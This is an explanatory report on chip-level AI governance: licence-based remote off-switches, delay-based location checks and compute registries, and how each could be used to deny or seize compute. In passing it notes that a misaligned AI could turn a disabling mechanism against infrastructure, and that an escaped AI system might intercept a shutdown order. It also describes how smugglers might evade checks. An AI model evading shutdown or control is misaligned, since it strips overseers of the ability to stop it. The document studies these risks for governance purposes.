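# Hardware shutdown mechanisms and compute registries as levers for seizing or denying AI capability

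## AI chips, and the three tools for controlling them

Hardware controls on AI are proposed ways of governing AI through the chips it runs on. Most of the proposals involve three tools: switching chips off remotely, checking where chips are, and keeping a central record of chips and their owners. Their designers mostly want to stop a dangerous AI system or catch smugglers. But someone who can stop a dangerous system by cutting off its chips can probably do the same to a rival's harmless one. Whether these tools would let their controller take AI capability from others, or deny it to them, depends a good deal on how the chips work and who holds which keys.

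An AI chip is a processor specialized for training and running AI models. Most are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first used for video games but also suit neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. Compute is the processing capacity that AI chips supply, and a cluster is many AI chips networked to work on one task.

Training, the process that turns data into a model, requires big clusters of chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the requirement for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single copy of the finished model can run on only a few. Serving many users at once also takes thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore restrict training and large commercial services much more easily than a single, privately run copy of a model.

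Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while Chinese companies held just over 5%. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, get almost all of their compute from cloud providers. Both therefore already depend on companies that could cut off their access.

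### Why compute attracts regulators

The standard account is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a report by authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere. It argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable mainly because of their size and electricity use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and most data centers are visible in satellite images. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of the world's stock of about 15 million H100 equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. However, an owner could hide a data center underground or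 inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show which models a data center is running.

Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. It is also, in economists' terms, rival, because two parties cannot use the same processing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they have been released or leaked. This difference matters for power because taking over a cluster deprives its owner of it, while copying a model does not.

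Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them, look up their speed, and calculate the most training an owner could have done in a given time. Sastry and colleagues give an H100's peak as 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a training run achieves 30% of it. At that rate, a 20,000-chip cluster performs about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would need about 195 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) required developers to report a model. A regulator who knows the cluster's size can therefore tell, without seeing any code, that nobody trained such a model on it in a month.

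Few firms can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and Barnett still describes the supply chain in 2026 as extremely concentrated. High-end data-center AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A rule that binds a few companies in a few allied countries would therefore cover nearly every new AI chip and almost no other chips.

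The concentration of the chip supply chain is convenient for a regulator, but it also raises a worry about the power of whoever enforces the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware governance repositions this concentration rather than removing it, turning a manufacturing bottleneck into a compliance checkpoint.

### The tools and their emergencies

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip without physical access to it. It is meant for emergencies in which an AI system is already dangerous or a line of development is about to produce one that is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a leading lab discovering that a typical way of building AI yields power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. AI companies have their own emergency procedures. At OpenAI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before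 disaster strikes*, staff who receive an alarm must pause the activity unless they can dismiss the alarm as false within 30 minutes. These procedures depend on the company's willingness to use them, whereas a switch in the chip would work regardless of who owned the chip. Most designs build the switch around an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip stops or slows down. The controller can then disable a chip by not renewing its licence, without having to send a shutdown order.

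A full stop is a crude response. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that it would disrupt every other workload on the same machines, and favors slowing chips by degrees. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, takes a different route: according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), it would oblige developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.)

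Location verification uses a chip's help to establish roughly where the chip is. It addresses smuggling, a slower emergency. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, the Georgetown University research center CSET calls it "indisputable" that chips reach unauthorized countries anyway. In the method CSET considers most practical, servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. CSET expects the method to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, though it also thinks the shortcomings have received too little attention. Location verification doesn't stop anything by itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining it with remote disablement to deactivate chips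 that turn up in a country under export controls.

A compute registry is a central record of AI chips or large clusters, their owners and their locations. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, chipmakers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to the registry, each chip has a unique identifier, and auditors look for missing chips. A registry would help against smuggling, but it would also help in a larger emergency described by Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his scenario, the major governments conclude that further frontier development is too dangerous to allow. They prohibit training above some amount of compute, move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers, and check one another's compliance. To do this, they would need to know where the chips are. Barnett thinks most would be fairly easy to find at present,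 because most AI compute is in relatively few large data centers. Smuggled chips and military sites would be harder to find.

A registry could also show someone who wants to seize AI chips what there is to take. In the same passage, Sastry and colleagues ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse a registry, but they leave the question to whoever builds one.

### Denial and seizure

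The controller is whoever can issue or withhold commands to chips, lawfully or not. This could be a regulator, a chipmaker, an official acting outside the law, or someone with a stolen key.

Suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, have 25,000 AI chips each. Every chip needs a new operating licence each month from a single agency, and the licence names the chip and the firm that may use it.

If the agency renews nobody's licence, all 100,000 chips stop. Preventing others from using their compute in this way is called denial. If the agency renews only C's and D's licences, it practices selective denial, which stops chosen parties while others continue to run. C's share of the working compute rises from a quarter to a half, although C has gained no chips. If the agency then reissues the licences for A's chips in C's name, C can run 50,000 chips, half of which belong to A. This is seizure, which means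 taking over the use of compute that belongs to someone else.

A disabled chip computes for nobody, so the attacker gains only a relative advantage, which depends on having working chips elsewhere. A re-licensed chip does add to what its new operator can do, but the licence only gives permission to use it. A's staff still have the keys to A's building and can cut the power, and C has to get its programs onto machines that A runs. A controller could therefore deny capability entirely from a distance, but seizing it would normally also require cooperation from the people on site, force, or a way into the software that manages the cluster.

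### Firmware, signatures and roots of trust

All of this rests on a few pieces of ordinary computer security.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its basic functions. Manufacturers can update it after sale, so they can add restrictions to chips that customers already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed using a firmware update to add a minimal licensing scheme, and estimated that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year.

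A public-key signature lets a chip distinguish a genuine command from a forged one. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to turn a message, such as "chip 4711 may run until March 31", into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing even one digit of the date makes the check fail. Nobody can feasibly derive the private key from the public one, so a manufacturer can put the public key in millions of chips while one office keeps the private key in a safe. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key, so the chip can't distinguish a lawful order from an unlawful one signed with the same key.

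An owner might try to avoid the licence check by replacing the firmware that performs it. A hardware root of trust is meant to prevent this. It is a part of the chip that the owner cannot rewrite, with keys that the manufacturer fuses in at the factory. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and loads only firmware that the manufacturer signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing an earlier study by the research organization RAND, reports that Nvidia's H100 already works this way. To get around the check, the owner would have to exploit a design flaw or physically attack the chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) cautions that commercial versions of these features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

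Remote attestation sends information the other way, from the chip to a distant party. Typically, the distant party sends a random number, and the chip replies with a signed statement containing that number and a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The random number shows that the reply is fresh, and the fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered the software. Google uses such mechanisms to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. In a licensing scheme, a regulator could ask for such a statement before renewing a license.

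### The reports of 2024

These features existed for commercial reasons. The proposal to use them to govern AI took shape in several reports in 2024. In January the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for every high-performance data-center AI chip to have a hardened security module that would block the chip if its firmware, or its operating licence where one was required, was out of date. CNAS presented this mainly as a better way to enforce export controls that needed no secret monitoring or back doors, and estimated that it would take the leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop. The Sastry report followed in February with a wider set of options: registries, remote enforcement and shared control over training runs. RAND's study of hardware-enabled governance, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, published the same year, worked out a licensing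 scheme in more detail.

Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026, Ansari surveyed twenty hardware mechanisms and rated chip registries and software-based location checks as near-term engineering. Ansari rated hardware off-switches and remote disablement as still needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement "highly speculative" and wrote that it carried a "potential for the abuse of power". They warned that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, might use a disabling mechanism against the infrastructure it was meant to protect. They also wrote that compute governance in general could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", and they wanted remote enforcement limited to a narrow set of cases, if it was adopted at all. However, their discussion of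 centralized power is short, and they do not work through how a key holder's command would reach the chip or what the key holder would gain from it.

Later writers have paid more attention to how the switch looks to those whose chips it could disable. Heim, a lead author of the Sastry report, observed in 2024 that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes up this point in arguing that no single government should be able to trigger such a switch. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since the authority to disable would be "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept. The obvious remedy is to split that authority among several jurisdictions, but Ansari found that nobody had yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

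## How a chip can be switched off from a distance

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block a signed order to stop by filtering it out or unplugging the network cable. If the chip needs regular licences to keep running, an owner who blocks the controller's messages causes it to stop.

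### The licence cycle

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the cycle has six steps:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The owner's systems pass the number to the controller.
3. The controller uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits. If the signature is valid and the number is the right one, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
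5. The allowance goes down by one with each operation.
6. At zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

(In the full design, thousands of small circuits on each chip go through these steps separately.)

Each licence works for only one random number, and the chip generates a new number every time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The numbers are 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

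The allowance can count operations, clock cycles or time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* gives a sample licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last a little under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that counting cycles leaves a loophole, because an idle chip uses none and its owner could secretly save them for later. They suggest requiring usage reports to close it. A secure clock in the chip would also work, since the licence would then run out on a fixed date.

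The chip checks the licence's signature itself, so it doesn't need a live connection to the controller. The owner could carry the random number out on a memory stick and bring the licence back the same way, which is why several authors call the scheme offline licensing. Working offline matters for data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest a one-way link for such sites, which would let licences in and nothing out. That wouldn't work with random numbers, because they have to leave the site before the controller can sign a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches* puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that some operators may worry about what else could leak out with it.

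The controller disables a chip by not issuing it a new licence. A regulator can therefore disable a smuggled chip without knowing where it is, and a controller with worse motives never has to issue an order that someone might leak. Petrie and colleagues note that proving no licence was issued is technically harder than proving one was, because the licence itself is the proof. An owner whose chips have stopped might struggle to show whether the controller refused to sign a licence or the licence got lost on the way.

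Because the controller stops a chip by withholding licences, a thief who steals the signing key can keep chips running that the controller wants to stop, but cannot stop a chip whose owner still receives licences from the controller. Anyone else who wants to stop other people's chips has to prevent the controller from signing licences, for instance by destroying its keys, or prevent the licences from arriving. *Near-Term Enforcement* proposes that a regulator sign the licences and chipmakers distribute them from their existing servers. A chipmaker then couldn't forge a licence but could fail to deliver one, although the regulator could send it another way, even by email.

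### Where the check takes place

James Petrie has worked on three designs for licensed chips. They differ mainly in where the check takes place, which affects who can change the rules later.

The quickest option is to put the check in firmware, as *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes. Each licence is a small signed file that specifies one chip, a serial number and an allowed number of clock cycles. The chip accepts the file only if the signature is valid and the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used, so the basic version doesn't need random numbers. An owner might try to reinstall older firmware that lacks the check, so the design also depends on rollback protection. This is a counter in the chip that can only go up and that sets the oldest firmware version the chip will load.

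Serial numbers let the controller sign a licence without waiting for a request from the chip, so an owner might stockpile licences. With twelve unused monthly licences, a chip could run for a year after the controller stopped signing them. The paper suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

The chip must also keep a permanent record of which licences it has used, and the memory best suited to this may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence takes one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can use one licence about every 18 days over a five-year life. Some existing chips might therefore be unable to support daily licences in this form. For chips without suitable memory, the paper proposes a variant that uses random numbers instead.

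In the firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could therefore use an update to replace the key or remove the check. This means the manufacturer can control the chip as well as the regulator can, whatever the law says.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of licence checks into the chip's circuits. Each check is part of a small circuit, called a security block, that does a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it has a valid licence. Someone trying to run the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the work they do. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight limit once designers add the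 usual protections against attack.

Because the public key is part of the circuit, no update can change it. This protects the chip from tampering, but if the wrong people get hold of the private key, nobody can give chips already sold a new controller. One of the paper's security goals is to prevent anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use, but it treats how the controller decides whom to license as out of scope. Its threat analysis covers people who want to run chips without permission or sabotage the licensing system, but not a controller who refuses a licence for bad reasons.

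A more ambitious proposal adds a guarantee processor, a separate and ideally open-source processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Both are sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure, and Petrie and colleagues call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The guarantee processor can access all the data and instructions going in and out, so a licence could be required only for certain activities, such as very large training runs. Ansari objects that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet established how much it would slow the chip.

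A guarantee processor would also let a controller do more than switch chips on and off. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. An owner who declined to install a newer version would then lose the use of the chip when the current licence ran out. If the same body signed both the licences and the rules, it could use the threat of a shutdown to impose any rule that the processor was able to enforce. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the use of the chips very cheaply. (Who signs, and whether several governments must agree, is a separate choice that the hardware leaves open.)

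The enclosure could be set up to destroy the chip if someone broke into it, but the designers keep that mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can abuse it to destroy the chip remotely. A controller could withhold a licence indefinitely, but the chip would work again once someone signed a new one.

### Stopping and slowing

In RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari reports, a GPU whose licence expires keeps running at 1% of its computational performance. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which restricts access to features of Intel's processors, as a commercial parallel. For training, 1% is nearly the same as off, because the 20,000-chip cluster that would need 195 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed would need more than 53 years at 1%.

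Milder restrictions look feasible too. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU, and restricted its L2 cache, which is fast on-chip memory. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while the model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond did roughly the reverse, mainly reducing performance during writing. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond. Whoever controlled these restrictions could choose how much to slow a chip and, to some extent, which kind of work to slow. However, the results come from a simulator, and the paper leaves open who would trigger the restrictions.

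### How licence length sets the speed

Suppose a controller licenses 100,000 chips for 30 days at a time and spreads the renewals evenly over the month. About 3,300 licences run out each day. If the controller stops signing, a tenth of the chips are off after three days, half after 15 days, and all of them by day 30. *Embedded Off-Switches* assumes in one calculation that each chip needs two licences a day instead. Half the chips would then be off within six hours and all of them within twelve.

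More generally, if licences last *T* days, the share of chips still running *t* days after the last signature is 1 − *t*/*T*, until it reaches zero. For the same 100,000 chips:

| Licence length | Chips stopping per hour | Half the chips off after | All chips off after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 46 | 45 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 139 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 1 day | 4,167 | 12 hours | 1 day |
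| 12 hours | 8,333 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

These figures assume that the chips run all the time and that nobody has hoarded licences.

If a dangerous AI system were running on these chips, 30-day licences would be of little use, since it would still have half of them after two weeks. A rival that the controller wanted to cripple would likewise have a couple of weeks to go to court or find other chips while at least half of its own kept running. Twelve-hour licences might help against the dangerous system, but they could also cost the rival all its chips before a court could act. No licence length favors stopping a dangerous system over crippling a rival, because the controller does both by refusing to sign new licences.

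Short licences also increase the work lost in accidental shutdowns. If the controller's servers failed for three days and every chip restarted as soon as they recovered, owners would lose a total of about 15,000 chip-days of work with 30-day licences and about 275,000 with 12-hour licences.

Staggering the renewals gives owners some protection. If every licence expired on the first of the month, a controller could renew them all as usual, wait until the last day, and then stop all 100,000 chips overnight. However, each licence states its own allowance, so a controller planning a shutdown could start issuing shorter ones. A 30-day term protects owners only if the controller cannot shorten it.

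Restarting a chip can also make it stop sooner. In the embedded design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the power goes off, and in the firmware design, the owner loses the rest of the current licence. An owner expecting a shutdown would want to avoid restarting any chips. A power cut at a site with embedded off-switches would stop every chip there until the controller signed new licences, even if the old ones had not run out.

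### When the controller falls silent

A cyberattack, a war or a broken cable might stop a controller from signing. A default-off chip would then stop, because it needs permission to continue, while a default-on chip would keep running, because it stops only when ordered to.

Licensed chips are off by default, so they stop working if the controller can no longer issue licences. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. It recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and having satellite links or couriers ready to deliver licences if the network fails. It also recommends licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs, though this fits poorly with its own calculation of two licences a day. A country that imports default-off chips depends on the foreign controller's stability and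 competence as well as its goodwill.

A default-on chip avoids this dependence because it keeps running if the controller disappears, but anyone who can block the shutdown order can also keep it running. A default-on switch would still suit a company that wanted to stop its own chips, since the company wouldn't block its own order. However, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* points out that if the company wanted to stop them because an AI system had escaped its control, the system might try to intercept the order.

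Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a chip keeps working in a limited way after its licence expires. This "baseline ruleset" might allow clusters too small to be dangerous, or workloads that the authorities have approved in advance, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. They compare it to a bill of rights. It would limit the controller's power only if the controller couldn't revoke it, but its main weakness is that nobody could then force owners to install a fix for a bug or loophole.

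Setting the limit is also difficult. Petrie and Aarne observe that a generous fallback would leave little scope for governance, while a very restrictive one would be almost the same as having no fallback. RAND's 1% is at the restrictive end. It would leave a firm that has 25,000 chips with the computing power of 250, spread over 25,000 very slow chips.

### What exists now

Nobody has yet demonstrated an AI chip that stops when its licence runs out. Ansari rates licensing as near-term engineering if it is built on the security features of today's commercial chips, but a version that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chip still needs research. Ansari rates remote disablement even lower, as speculative, for political reasons.

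Current chips already have many of the necessary parts. The H100 loads only signed firmware and has rollback protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the confidential-computing mode on Nvidia's GPUs, notes that some of the firmware typically arrives with Nvidia's ordinary driver releases, which makes it easier to update. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that the manufacturer could reprogram. Nvidia has also restricted its own products before, limiting cryptocurrency mining in 2021. According to *Near-Term Enforcement*, a licence check would probably be simpler than that, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

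Turning these parts into an off-switch would require Nvidia to write and sign new firmware, but the company objects to kill switches. Owners would then have to install it. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests compelling them by law or, failing that, making the update a condition of their warranties or future purchases. The H100's counters, which record operations and power use, could measure use against an allowance, but Ansari warns that Nvidia built them for debugging and not to resist tampering.

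*Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina) reports that Nvidia's Sentry, announced in September 2026, monitors AI agents and can quarantine one within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) describes the launch as an attempt to control agents with hardware and software safeguards. Some news reports call Sentry a kill switch, but it isolates an agent, whereas an expired licence stops the chip regardless of what its programs are doing.

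An owner with physical access to a chip could also attack the hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement* accepts that its firmware scheme is vulnerable to such attacks, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari agrees that even a state would find it impractical to alter that many chips one at a time, and considers sabotage during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states because it could compromise an entire production run.

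Estimates of development time vary with the design. In 2024 *Near-Term Enforcement* put it at three months for a firmware prototype and six for a sturdier version. More than two years later there is no public prototype, probably more because of chipmakers' lack of interest than because of difficult engineering, though it's hard to be sure until someone tries. Petrie and Aarne think a guarantee processor could be ready in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing equipment. They favor putting it in the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of its cluster, because operators can replace the controller without a redesign of the chip.

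Building the check into the chip would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones useless for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began in January 2027, the changeover would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus the four years that Ansari reports for widespread deployment, gives a similar range of 5.5 to 8 years. Both ranges could be too short if the world's stock of chips grows more slowly, because older chips would then stay useful for longer.

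*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a large share of the world's compute would remain outside any such scheme in the meantime. A controller who stopped signing during those years would shut down the newest clusters and leave older ones running, so the owners of old chips would gain on everyone else.

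## How a chip's location can be checked, and what follows from knowing it

A controller who signs operating licences can stop a smuggled chip from running without finding it. No AI chip needs such a licence yet, so the US government has to enforce its export rules by working out where chips go after they are sold.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill of that name, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives a CNAS estimate of 100,000 in a year, but adds that the true number could be from tens of thousands to a million. It also quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, who estimates that smuggled chips make up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity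 for training AI models.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports.

### Timing a reply

Delay-based location verification, the method that CSET considers most practical, relies on the travel time of a signal. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark confirms which chip replied and records how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel both ways in that time, so

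distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signing the reply and passing through routers also take time.

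A slow reply shows very little, since the chip could be in another country or nearby with a bad connection. The owner can't prepare replies in advance, because the number is random. A computer near the landmark can't answer for a chip elsewhere unless it has a copy of the chip's key. Without the key, it would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for a reply.

Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, tried the idea on measured internet delays. In their example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The reply is fast enough to rule out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes five times as long and no longer rules out China, so a regulator has grounds to ask where the chip is. The table gives both cases, along with a third pair of cities from the same paper:

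| Chip and landmark | Actual distance | Round trip | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at light speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo and Osaka | about 400 km | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai and Osaka | about 1,360 km | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |
| Seoul and Shanghai | about 870 km | 356 ms | 35,600 km | 53,400 km |

Signal delay sets only a loose limit on how far away a chip can be, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. The delay between Seoul and Shanghai is so long that it doesn't rule out any location on Earth, since no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart.

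The result also depends on the signal speed the test assumes. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but if the test assumes that speed, even the honest chip in Tokyo fails, because the resulting 1,400 km radius around Osaka includes Shanghai. Brass and Aarne expect that honest chips might fail more than half the time under this assumption. Assuming the speed of light in fiber avoids many of these failures, although a smuggler with a laser or radio link might in theory send signals faster than that.

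### Precision, cost and cheating

Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must be within range of all of them. An unsigned implementation brief, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. The Center for AI Safety gives a figure of about 50 miles. According to Brass and Aarne, the median error can fall below 10 km under ideal conditions but can reach 1,000 km. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

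GPS can be accurate to a few meters, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

With an error of 100 km, it is usually possible to tell which country a chip is in, but it may not be when the chip is near a border. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland. A smuggler could register chips in Gdańsk, run them in Kaliningrad, and delay the replies slightly so that the estimated area covered both cities.

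A smuggler could also lease dark fiber, which is spare optical cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. If the landmarks were calibrated on ordinary traffic, the faster line makes a chip seem closer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. At the prices implied by the Center for AI Safety's estimate, the higher figure is about the value of three smuggled chips, so the cost would hardly deter anyone with thousands of them.

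Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key and use another computer to answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

A chip can't reply until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so the method would miss a diversion while the chip was in transit, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. If the chip never came online afterwards, the lack of a reply would be the only clue. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that this is weak evidence, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centers deliberately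 stay off the internet.

Even by the highest estimate, the system would cost a tiny fraction of what the smuggled chips are worth. Brass and Aarne think that several dozen landmark servers would be enough for the whole world, with more of them near restricted countries, and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. They estimate that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, so 50 servers would cost between about $0.4 million and $1.1 million over three years. CSIS gives a much higher estimate of $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, plus up to $1 million for new firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud servers, so a new network may be unnecessary.

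### The Chip Security Act

The established way to check on exported chips is to send an inspector. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included replacing the missing machines with non-working replicas that carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Asking each machine to sign a random number would probably have exposed the replicas, because they couldn't have produced a signature.

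The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections, companies' attestations that they still control their chips, and ping-based signals, a form of delay-based verification. Only the ping-based option needs anything from the chip itself. Rehman's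 main complaint about the inspections is that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came.

The department would also study "enhanced" mechanisms and could require them later. Rehman calculates that they might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

The bill is not yet law. Its supporters hope to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to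 China that committee members want in the final defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Chipmakers' public and private statements about whether tracking is feasible seem to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview MIT Technology Review published on November 12, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster as saying the company "never put anything in writing" but that its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

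Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, so Foster is the only source for the account. It is still plausible. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

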